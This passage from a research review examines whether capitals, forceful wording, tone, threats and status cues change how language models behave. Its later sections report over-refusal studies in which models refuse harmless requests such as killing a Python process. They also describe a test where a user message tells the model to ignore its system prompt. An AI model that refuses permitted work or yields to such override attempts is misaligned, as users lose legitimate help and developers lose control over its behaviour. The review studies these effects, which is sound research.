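| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | +8.95 | +1.1 | −12.78 |

A larger increase in attention doesn't mean a larger gain in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B gained nearly seven times as much accuracy from capitals as Qwen2.5-7B did, with less than a third of the increase in attention. Qwen2.5-14B also gained more than Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing the two gives no evidence that a somewhat larger model is less affected.

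Dillitzer and colleagues argue that alternating case does harm by drawing attention to the answer, which leaves too little for the surrounding text because attention weights have a fixed total. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect peaked, alternating case raised attention to the answer by 2.78 points overall and by 18.9 points in one head, while capitals raised it by 1.1 points overall. A simpler explanation is that the model has trouble recognizing the word. *TokSuite* (2025) found that changing a single character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, and that such errors tend to do more harm with tokenizers that usually keep words whole. *TokSuite* studied typing errors, not capitals, but "tArGeT" breaks up in much the same way.

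The casing study's coding results are another reason to doubt that attention drives accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, capitalizing the target raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 11.9% to 17.0%. Putting the whole problem in lowercase also raised it to 17.0%, though attention to the target barely changed. To test whether attention caused any of the changes in accuracy, the researchers would have to alter the attention weights but not the text and see whether the answers changed. They leave this test to future work.

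### Are reasoning models less affected?

Two of the nine text models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Capitals and alternating case seemed to have little effect on them. Accuracy typically changed by less than 0.5 points, and the largest rises in average attention were 0.23 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 for gpt-oss-20B. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning weakens the effect of typography because the model works with the meaning of the words and loses track of how they were typed. If so, developers would have less reason to worry about capitals, since the Claude and GPT models they warn about can also reason before answering.

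But these two models already scored close to zero with normal text. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 3.7% of MMLU-Pro questions and 6.8% of ARC-Challenge questions right, while gpt-oss-20B got 0.3% and 0.9%. Guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, and about 25% on ARC-Challenge, where most have four. Scores this far below chance suggest that the test failed to capture the models' answers, perhaps because it cut them off while they were still reasoning. Accuracy measured this way would hardly change even if capitals had a strong effect.

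The attention results don't support the idea of a buffer either. The researchers measured attention before the model generated its first token, so no reasoning had yet taken place that could filter anything out. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also started from a far lower level, with only about 0.3% of its attention on the answer in normal text. Capitals raised that share by about half and alternating case by about two-thirds, similar to the relative increases in Qwen2.5-7B.

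Among the models that also take images, the two reasoning models reacted more strongly than the others. The researchers changed the case of a written description and left the picture unchanged. On average, the changes reduced attention to the image by about 12% and shifted it to the text. The largest drop, almost 44%, occurred in Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking when the label of an object was in capitals and the rest of the description was in alternating case. It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to capitals.

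### Could the extra tokens explain the shift?

Capitals often split a word into more tokens. In Llama 3's tokenizer, "running" is one token and "RUNNING" is two. Mistral's tokenizer splits "RUNNING" into three. Because the researchers added up the attention on all the answer's tokens, splitting the answer could raise its total even if capitalization had no other effect. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention equally over 20 tokens, one of which is the answer. The answer gets 5% of the attention, but if capitals split it into three tokens, it gets 3 out of 22, or about 14%.

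The published token counts allow a rough estimate of whether attention per token rose in Qwen2.5-7B. Its prompts averaged 202 tokens. Capitalizing only the answer added 1.32%, or about 2.7 tokens, and alternating case added 4.44%, or about nine. If an answer is normally n tokens long, capitals multiplied its length by 1 + 2.7/n and its attention by about 1.49. Attention per token therefore rose only if the average answer was longer than about 5.5 tokens. For alternating case, the threshold is about 14 tokens.

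Dillitzer and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. If the answers averaged ten tokens, each token in a capitalized answer received more attention than usual, and each token in an alternating-case answer received less. Alternating-case answers might then attract more attention only because they contain more tokens. This calculation ignores differences between the benchmarks. It also relies on the appendix's description of the measure. The main text instead describes an average over the answer's tokens, which extra tokens wouldn't inflate in this way. The appendix is probably right, because attention spread evenly over a 202-token prompt would give each token only 0.5%, far below the 4.2% reported for the answer.

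The researchers give several reasons for rejecting this explanation. One is a comparison of two patterns that both put the answer in alternating case. The prompts grew by 10.82% when the surrounding text was in capitals and by 4.36% when it was in lowercase, yet attention to the answer rose by similar amounts, 2.44 and 2.75 points. But the answer was the same in both patterns, so the difference in length came from the surrounding text, and the comparison doesn't show what happens when the answer splits.

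Gemma-2 is better evidence, because it showed the same kind of shift even though its tokenizer keeps "RUNNING" whole. However, that tokenizer still splits some words further when they are in capitals, such as "UNBELIEVABLY".

The researchers also took 500 short sentences and selected those that the tokenizer split the same way after the case changed. Attention to the target word still rose in these sentences, by 0.54 points in capitals and 2.35 points in alternating case, and the researchers report both increases as statistically significant. This is their most direct evidence that splitting doesn't fully explain the effect. However, they don't report how many sentences were left, and few words would keep the same number of tokens in alternating case. They also describe the token IDs as unchanged, which can't be true, because a model given the same IDs would receive the same input.

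A cleaner test would keep the letters the same and change only how they are split into tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) does this for another purpose. For the casing study, researchers could split a lowercase answer into as many tokens as its capitalized version. If attention rose just as much, splitting would account for the shift. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to think that capitals attract some attention of their own, but the 2.06-point shift probably overstates their effect.

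### Correct answers are not rules

The most important difference between a capitalized rule and a capitalized answer is relevance. In the casing study, the capitalized target was always part of the correct answer, so more attention to it could only help. People complain about overtriggering when a capitalized rule is irrelevant to the request, but the study never capitalized an irrelevant phrase on its own.

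The researchers also excluded the system prompt, where developers put many of their rules, from their measurements. A real system prompt may contain thousands of tokens, including dozens of capitalized words. More attention to one of these words might mean less attention to others, so the effect of a single capitalized phrase in a short question is a poor guide to its effect in a long prompt.

Rules also use different words from the benchmark answers, which were often technical terms or names that tend to split into several tokens when capitalized. "MUST" and "NEVER" are common English words, and a tokenizer is more likely to store the capitalized forms of common words whole. If splitting produced much of the measured shift, capitalizing these words might attract less extra attention than capitalizing a technical term. But people often write "NEVER" in warnings, so a model may have learned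 a stronger association with that word than with a capitalized chemical name. The study didn't test such words separately, so it can't settle this.

Dillitzer and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. But the standard text models they tested had also gone through instruction tuning, and the team didn't test versions without it for comparison, so the effect could come from either stage. The distinction matters because developers can change instruction tuning between releases much more easily than they can change how people write online. The models were also small by current standards, so the results can't confirm or refute what Anthropic reports about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

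### Do models understand what emphasis means?

Models treat capitals as a sign of prominence, not just as unusual spelling. In a further test, Dillitzer and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B the 500 short sentences and asked it to name the one word that had received its "primary focus". It named the target word 12.6% of the time with normal text and 93.0% of the time when only the target was in capitals. When the target was the only lowercase word in a sentence of capitals, the figure was 9.0%, although that word is also easy to spot. The model was evidently responding to capitals rather than to contrast. These answers don't prove that it can observe its own attention, since a person asked the same question about the sentence would probably choose the word in capitals too.

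An experiment on Claude suggests that models also link capitals to loudness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. The researchers then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In the paper's example, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. The models tested could identify such additions only some of the time, and an association with shouting doesn't show how much more strictly a model follows a rule written in capitals.

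Capitals can also change what an instruction means, depending on which word they emphasize. On the most natural reading, "Only email customers about REFUNDS" rules out emailing customers about anything else, while "Only email CUSTOMERS about refunds" rules out emailing anyone else about refunds. Linguists call the emphasized part of a sentence the focus, and "only" is one of several words whose meaning depends on it.

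Current models handle differences in emphasis fairly well. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasized. Each pair came with a context that made one version better. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the emphasis in the reply belongs on the recipient. Pasternak marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold type, italics and underlining.

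Pasternak first counted a model as right about a pair if it assigned the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one, given the context. A model with no grasp of focus would be right about half the time, and all 17 models did significantly better than that. He also asked the models which sentence was better, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option. Small models did poorly on this test, but the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 95.3%.

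Some of the success might have come from the sentences themselves, because some words are more natural to emphasize than others. To check, Pasternak removed the contexts. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, but much worse than before, so they must have been using the contexts. He then replaced the markers with random strings of symbols, such as "$:#" before a word and "#:$" after it. Accuracy fell, but judging by the probabilities, every model still beat chance. The models had therefore learned something more general than the usual meaning of capitals or bold type.

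These results show that models can often distinguish correctly placed emphasis from misplaced emphasis, but none of the sentence pairs tested whether a model can identify how binding an emphasized rule is. Pasternak also combines the results for all eight markers, so there is no separate score for capitals.

### Emphasis in speech

In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied a different kind of emphasis, the stress people put on words when reading aloud. Software had labeled each word in a set of English audiobooks as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on the reader's pitch, loudness and timing. The text models had to predict these labels from the words alone, without capitals or other marks to show where the reader had placed the stress.

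For one model, Qwen3.8 27B, the researchers compared asking the model directly with training a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to make predictions. The probe labeled 66.7% of the words correctly. When asked directly, the model labeled 58.6% correctly, or 62.0% after seeing 500 labeled examples. Giving each word its most common label in the training data, which requires no language model, also scored 62.0%.

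The probe was trained on far more labeled words than the prompt contained, so its advantage could have come from that training. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. It scored only 62.9%, which suggests that most of the extra information was in the model's later layers. They also compared stressed and unstressed occurrences of the same word in different sentences. The original probe ranked the stressed occurrence higher about 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own answers after 500 examples and 52% for the first-layer probe. The model's answers therefore reflected some of the context, but not all the information a probe could find.

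When asked directly, the commercial models seemed to rely on a rule of thumb. GPT-4o gave the highest level of stress to the last word in 81.4% of the utterances, while the readers did so in 31.9%. Even a model that understood the text perfectly couldn't have scored perfectly, because much of the stress was the reader's own choice. When two people read the same passage, their labels matched on only 63.8% of the words.

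The study concerns words that narrators stress in speech, which differ from capitalized words in written orders. It also uses "represent" to mean that a trained classifier can recover the information, which doesn't show that the model uses it when it writes. Still, the gap between the probe and the model's answers is a reason to be cautious about asking a model which of its instructions it considers most important. A developer who suspects that a capitalized rule has too much influence might ask this, but the answer might only describe where emphasis usually goes.

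## Does emphatic wording change what models do?

Forceful wording changes what models do in some experiments, though often because it also changes the request. Politeness, threats and promised tips barely change average scores on hard exam questions, even when the answers to individual questions shift a lot. Few researchers have tested capitals alone. No published experiment on current frontier models appears to put a rule in capitals and include cases where the rule shouldn't apply.

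### Modal verbs

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts in matched sets that differed in one linguistic feature at a time. One feature was the modal verb, a word such as "may", "should" or "must" that expresses possibility, permission or obligation. To test it, they asked models about movie reviews with questions such as "Must you find this movie review positive?" and "Would you find this movie review positive?" They ran each prompt on 500 examples per dataset and counted a model as correct if it assigned the higher probability to the right answer, "yes" or "no".

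On SST, a dataset of short reviews, LLaMA 30B was right 75.5% of the time when the prompt used "must" and 86.0% when it used "would". For OPT 30B, another open model, "must" was the best of the seven modal verbs, at 82.9%, and "might" was the worst, at 66.0%. But on IMDB, which has longer reviews, OPT 30B scored lowest with "must".

The most forceful word in the set, "must", helped or hurt depending on the model and the dataset, so force is a poor explanation for the differences. "Must you find this movie review positive?" is an unusual question that sounds more like a complaint than an order, and its oddness may have caused some of the errors. Leidinger and colleagues also compared questions with orders, such as "Tell me if you find this movie review positive," and found that neither form was better overall. With orders, the small model OPT 1.3B scored 11 points lower on SST and 16 points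 higher on IMDB.

Changing the modal verb in the prompt shifted the score of OPT-IML 30B, an instruction-tuned version of OPT 30B, by less than a point on SST but by almost 4 points on IMDB. Its developers had tuned it on both datasets, so it may be less stable on unfamiliar tasks.

Words like "must" have a more consistent effect on whether models classify a sentence as expressing an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models 445 everyday scenarios that involve no duty, with and without "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of them as obligations without any of these words and 98% with one. Llama-3.1-8B was the least affected of the six models compared, but its rate still rose from 0% to 54%. Averaged across models, "must" had the strongest effect (86%) and "have to" the weakest (64%).

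People respond to these words too, so the researchers collected human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Adding a modal raised the average human rating of the everyday scenarios from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90, a change more than three times as large. Few experiments on wording include human ratings for comparison, so this study is some of the best evidence that a model gives a word more force than its writer is likely to have meant.

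One objection is that the main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about duty and permission. On a grammatical reading, "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is deontic because it contains "should", even though nobody is obliged to own an umbrella. But Park and colleagues report the same bias when they asked whether the sentence was an obligation, and when they asked whether it "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o also erred in the other direction. It gave sentences that described real duties without a modal an average of 0.30, while people gave them 3.11. It seems to have relied on the keyword in both cases. However, these prompts only tested how models classify sentences, and a model that calls umbrella advice an obligation might still apply a "must" in its own system prompt sensibly.

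### Orders and absolute words

Models obey a rule more often when the prompt asserts its priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a system prompt with one constraint, such as writing at least 10 sentences, and a user message with a conflicting one, such as writing fewer than 5. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. In one condition, the researchers reinforced the system prompt's constraint with the sentence "You must always follow this constraint". They tested 1,200 combinations of tasks and constraints in short prompts, and again in longer, more realistic ones. The table shows how often each model followed only the system prompt's constraint.

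| Model | Short, plain | Short, reinforced | Long, plain | Long, reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Obedience rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of about 10 points in short prompts and 5 in long ones. This isn't overreaction, because the reinforced rule was the one that should have taken priority. Even the best result, GPT-4o's 63.8%, was well below the 90.8% it scored with only one constraint to follow. The added sentence has no capitals and, unlike the plain version, states that the rule holds in every case. A calmer statement of the same priority might have worked as well.

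Absolute words seem to have less effect when the rule is already exact. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of asking for an answer of an exact length. Their main analysis covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 100 short requests and three responses to each version. "Do not use more or fewer than 8 words" and its equivalents for other lengths produced the right length 39.0% of the time. Changing "Do not" to "Never" raised this to 40.8%, while the plain "Answer using exactly 8 words" reached 49.5%.

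The scores for "Never" and "Do not" differ by only 1.8 points, while the confidence intervals for comparing each with the plain version are about 12 points wide, so "Never" may have added nothing to the effect of "Do not". Gentler wording was no safer, as "Avoid using any number of words other than 8" scored lowest of the six original versions, at 28.9%, though another sentence beginning with "Avoid" scored 46.9%.

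Word order mattered more than the choice between "Do not" and "Never". In nine of the models, a positive instruction that put the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8", scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain version. It can therefore be easy to mistake an effect of sentence structure for an effect of emphasis.

The effect is much larger when the forceful version asks for something different. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compared tools with assertive cues in their descriptions against the same tools with their original descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly used the assertive version in 84.9% of cases and the original in 2.4%. The figures for Hammer 2.1-7B, another small model, were 88.3% and 2.3%. As in Faghih and colleagues' test, these results show which of two tools the models prefer, not how often they make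 needless calls.

### A demand for straight answers

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines a different behavior, hedging, which is the use of phrases such as "perhaps" and "it depends". The student wrote 100 questions in three versions each and put every version once to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 900 responses in all. The first version was the bare question, the second invited the model to share caveats and nuances, and the third added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in every response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

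On questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average rating was 2.38 with the invitation, 1.59 with the bare question and 0.43 with the demand. The paper's headline effect size, a Cohen's d of 2.67, compares the demand with the invitation, which encouraged hedging. It means that the two averages differ by 2.67 standard deviations. Compared with the bare question, the demand lowered the rating by 1.16 points, a smaller but still very large effect (d of about 1.6). On factual questions, the models hardly hedged even without the demand, so the demand could reduce hedging very little.

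"No maybes, no qualifiers" tells a model not to hedge, and the models did as the user asked. The student acknowledges that the versions differed in content as well as tone. The published experiment has no polite version, such as "Please answer without qualifiers", which would have helped separate the two. The ratings are also rough, since a human rater who checked 100 of them agreed exactly with 67%, though 92% were within one point.

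Under the demand, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is not ethical, then criticized its own answer as misleading because it had removed the qualifiers. A test of overreaction might look for similar omissions in answers that need a qualifier, such as a drug dose that depends on body weight. If a model dropped that qualifier because of an impatient tone, without being told to, it would clearly be overreacting.

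### Politeness, tips and threats

Politeness is a cleaner test of tone, because "please" doesn't usually change what the writer wants. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. One version began "Please answer the following question", and another began "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers counted how many questions each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in a majority.

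Five of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order you" showed no significant difference. In the sixth, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini usually got right was 6.6 points lower with "I order you". GPT-4o's share was 4 points higher with that wording, but that could be chance. Removing a sentence that told the model how to format its answer lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time by 8.6 points, so the formatting instruction mattered more than courtesy did.

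On some individual questions, however, the wording made a large difference. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the polite and commanding versions of one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The ten largest differences in each direction average about 36 points in size. Most of these are unlikely to be due to chance, since 17 of the 20 remain significant after a strict correction for testing 198 questions.

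These differences mostly cancel out in the average because they go in opposite directions. The ten largest in one direction add up to 315 points and the ten largest in the other add up to 399, which leaves a net difference of 84 points. Averaged over all 198 questions, that is only 0.4 points.

A developer whose product asks much the same question thousands of times could therefore see a large effect from wording that doesn't change a benchmark average. But the experiment doesn't show that the command's forcefulness caused the differences in GPT-4o's answers. Two equally neutral phrasings, such as "Answer this question" and "Here is a question to answer", might produce differences just as large. To attribute the effect to forcefulness, researchers would have to show that forceful wording causes larger differences than neutral rewording does.

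In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested bribes and threats on five models, using the same 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, with 25 runs per prompt. The eight additions to the prompt included "I'll tip you a trillion dollars if you answer this question correctly", "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and the milder "This is very important to my career!" Testing each addition on each model gave 40 comparisons with the unmodified prompt per question set. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, where chance alone would produce about two in each set. Most effects were small, and none was consistent across models. The largest improvement, almost 10 points on the engineering questions, came from a story about earning money for a mother's cancer treatment, and occurred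 only with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers again report large changes on individual questions, from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 35, but these are less convincing than the earlier ones. When a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 25 runs with the same prompt will differ by 28 points or more about one time in twenty. If each reported change compares 25 runs with 25 others, a search through hundreds of questions would turn up some changes of this size by chance.

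One threat, written as an email between two colleagues, did reliably lower scores. The email said the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly every time. Both Gemini models did worse on the engineering questions because they sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. The threat itself may not have been the cause, since a friendly email in the same place might have distracted them just as much.

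Other studies disagree about whether tone matters. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reports that rude prompts improved accuracy and treats this as evidence that models are sensitive to superficial cues. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a larger set of 570 questions, GPT-4o's average accuracy over ten runs was nearly identical across tones: 88.5% with very polite prompts, 88.6% with sycophantic ones and 88.7% with threats. Individual runs with the very polite prompts ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, so testing each tone only once could easily have shown a difference in either direction. Tone may affect length a little more reliably. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that prompts without polite wording produced just over 14 extra output tokens on average, about the length of a short sentence.

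### Status and consensus

Prompts can also apply social pressure by saying who wants something. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting constraints in a single user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. Other versions contrasted a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, or the support of 90% of surveyed experts with that of a minority. Among responses that satisfied only one of the constraints, the researchers counted how often it was the one with the higher-status backing.

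GPT-4o-mini sided with the majority of experts in 77.8% of these responses, Qwen-7B in 65.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 62.0%. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the models sided with the system prompt only 47.5%, 14.4% and 23.6% of the time, respectively. Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more than the official roles do.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of status. Each constraint had the higher status half the time, so a model that ignored status would score 50%. Against that baseline, the expert majority clearly affected all three models. The CEO affected GPT-4o-mini (70.0%) but hardly affected Qwen-7B (54.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.4% for the CEO, which would mean that it usually preferred the intern's constraint, unless the researchers calculated the score differently. The low scores for the system prompt could be partly due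 to position, because the user's constraint always came later and next to the task.

If a message contains conflicting requests from a CEO and an intern and doesn't say which to follow, most human assistants would choose the CEO's, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment shows that status changes behavior, but not how much it should.

### Capitals

Anand's blog post *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?* describes a rare test that changed only the capitals. In one case, the system prompt told the model to reply only with "42", and the user told it to ignore that and give the date. Anand ran ten such cases on each of 36 models, with the user's message first in normal case and then in capitals. The user had no authority to override the system prompt either way, so a model that broke the system prompt's rule more often when the message was in capitals would be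 giving the capitals undue weight.

Anand reports that the better models gave in to capitals about 2% to 3% more often, and warns that the sample is small and the effect weak. Ten cases per model are far too few to detect a shift that small. Each model's score can change only in steps of 10 points. A model that keeps to the rule 90% of the time will score 10 out of 10 in 35% of such tests (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If capitals lowered its true rate to 87%, it would still score 10 out of 10 in 25% of them. At a true rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 points, for a single score and about 13 points for the difference between two scores, which is more than four times the reported shift.

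Combining the models gives a larger sample, but it reverses the shift. In the full results of *System Prompt Overrides*, the 36 models followed the system prompt in 220 of 360 cases when the user wrote normally and in 225 when the user wrote in capitals.

The pattern Anand noticed appears among the 13 models that first scored at least 8 out of 10. Their combined successes fell from 122 out of 130 to 112 when the user's message was in capitals. But Anand also reran the normal messages at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the same models' successes fell to 116 without capitals. The other 23 models rose from 98 successes to 107 in that rerun, and to 113 with capitals. This looks like regression to the mean, in which models that scored high partly through good luck, or low partly through bad luck, tend to move toward the middle on a second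 try. The difference between 116 and 112 successes among the 13 models could easily be due to chance.

### When the action isn't wanted

The best available test of instructions about unneeded actions concerns tool calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks ranging from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to hard ones that a model can almost never solve without a tool. They tested six open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from "tool use is mandatory" to "do not use any tools". With no instruction about tool use, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

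Telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced both needed and unneeded calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard tasks for each one-call reduction in calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made about 0.5 fewer calls per easy task and 0.3 fewer per hard task, with little effect on accuracy. The milder wording "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

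The models' internal activity often distinguished tasks that needed a tool from tasks that didn't. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activity just before it responded. Given one task of each kind, the probes would rank them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. A prompt can therefore change how readily a model acts without helping it make good use of the information it already represents. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 72 system prompts, which changed models' overall leaning more than their ability to tell cases apart. Those prompts varied in aim and clarity but not in emphasis.

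The "mandatory" prompt is the closest of Sun and colleagues' conditions to "You MUST use this tool", but it literally requires a call on every task, so a model that used a calculator for 12 + 7 would be obeying it. A test for overreaction would need to limit the rule to difficult tasks and compare versions of the prompt with and without emphasis. Even an ordinary verb can change how a model interprets a request, through its meaning rather than its emphasis. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that replacing "write" with "discuss" in a coding request can make Qwen3-8B answer in text when it would otherwise have called a tool.

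*ContextAdapt* (2026), conversely, tests whether models recognize documented exceptions to professional rules but doesn't vary emphasis. Models kept to the default rule in 3.5% of the relevant responses where an exception applied, and invoked an exception without grounds in 1.3%. Running the same cases with the default rule in capitals would come close to testing emphasis and exceptions together. If models then kept to the default rule more often than 3.5% of the time, the capitals would be making them apply it where its writer had allowed an exception.

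Coding agents would be another good place to study this, because some already put emphatic wording around their users' rules. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code adds a notice labeled "IMPORTANT" when it gives the model a project's instruction file. The notice says that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". A casual note about how to print progress messages thus gets the same emphasis as a rule against deleting data. Agents tend to follow such a note even after changes to the project's code have made it wrong.

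The capitals may contribute to this, but the paper also attributes it to people phrasing such notes as commands and to how developers train models to rank their inputs. OpenAI's Codex CLI delivers its instruction file under a plain heading and inside a tag. Comparing the two products wouldn't isolate the notice's effect, because they also run different models. Researchers would need to remove the notice from one agent and leave everything else the same.

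Existing experiments on instruction files have examined features other than emphatic wording. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varies the structure of the file, and notes that popular advice about such files lacks controlled tests that change one feature at a time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents' compliance with individual instructions clusters strongly around two levels. An average for the whole file would hide this, much as the average over exam questions hid the effects of "please". If capitals mattered only for a few rules between those levels, researchers would have to report results rule by rule to detect the effect.

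### Sensitivity or oversensitivity?

The behavioral evidence is too weak to establish that capitalizing a rule alone changes what models do. The differences Anand found are no larger than those from a rerun. Dillitzer and colleagues capitalized correct answers, not rules, so their casing study doesn't test this. Neither experiment demonstrates oversensitivity or rules it out.

Stronger wording has the clearest effects. Models obeyed a system prompt more when it said "must always", and hedged less when a user demanded a straight answer. This sensitivity is mostly what a writer would want. Only Park and colleagues offer good evidence of oversensitivity. The models they tested reacted to "must" far more strongly than people did, but this evidence concerns how models classify sentences.

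Social pressure has mixed effects. A claim of expert consensus changed which instruction models followed, while threats and tips had little average effect on exam scores. These effects show sensitivity, but they can't show oversensitivity without an agreed view of how much weight models should give a CEO or a panel of experts. The shutdown email comes closest to showing oversensitivity, since nobody wanted Gemini to answer the email and skip the question, but the model may have reacted to the email's format rather than its threat.

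## Do single words set off a reaction whatever the sentence means?

A single word can make a language model refuse a harmless request that it would have answered if the word were replaced with a synonym. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it is the best-measured case of a model reacting to a word despite its meaning in context. The rest of the sentence usually still affects whether the model refuses. No published experiment appears to show that models react to "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" in the same way.

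### Safe and unsafe uses of the same word

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They then changed the safe questions as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacts only to "kill" will refuse both. The unsafe questions also identify models that answer everything, which would do perfectly on the safe questions.

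With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe questions. It partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. The prompt's general instruction about safety therefore made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions.

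Röttger and colleagues attribute these failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model relies too much on particular words. They suggest that "killing" mostly appeared in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the data.

Some of the refusals don't fit that explanation well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 recognized the harmless context but still declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Those questions as a whole resemble a real invasion of privacy, so a single word may not have triggered the refusals.

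Each XSTest pair uses the same word with two different meanings, which shows whether a model can tell the uses apart. To find out whether the word itself causes the refusal, researchers also need pairs that replace the word without changing the meaning, such as "kill a Python process" and "stop a Python process".

### Has over-refusal become rarer?

Results from XSB, a successor to XSTest, suggest that it has, at least for some models. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts for it with the help of language models. The table combines full and partial refusals of safe prompts.

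| Model | Test | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | XSTest | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | XSTest | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | XSTest | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | XSTest | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | XSB | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | XSB | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | XSB | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | XSB | 3.9% |

The text of the XSB paper gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, but its results table lists that figure for role-play prompts alone. XSB and XSTest also use different questions and slightly different scoring rules. If a model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, XSB counts that as a partial refusal, while XSTest accepts an answer that rejects such a question as meaningless.

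A model can also improve its score on safe prompts by refusing less of everything. Mistral 7B did well on XSTest because it would answer almost anything, including most of the unsafe questions. DeepSeek-R1 was more lenient in general than Qwen2-VL-7B, refusing 81.3% of XSB's unsafe prompts compared with about 90.9%, but it also distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones better. The gap between its refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts, in log-odds, is about 4.7, compared with about 3.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

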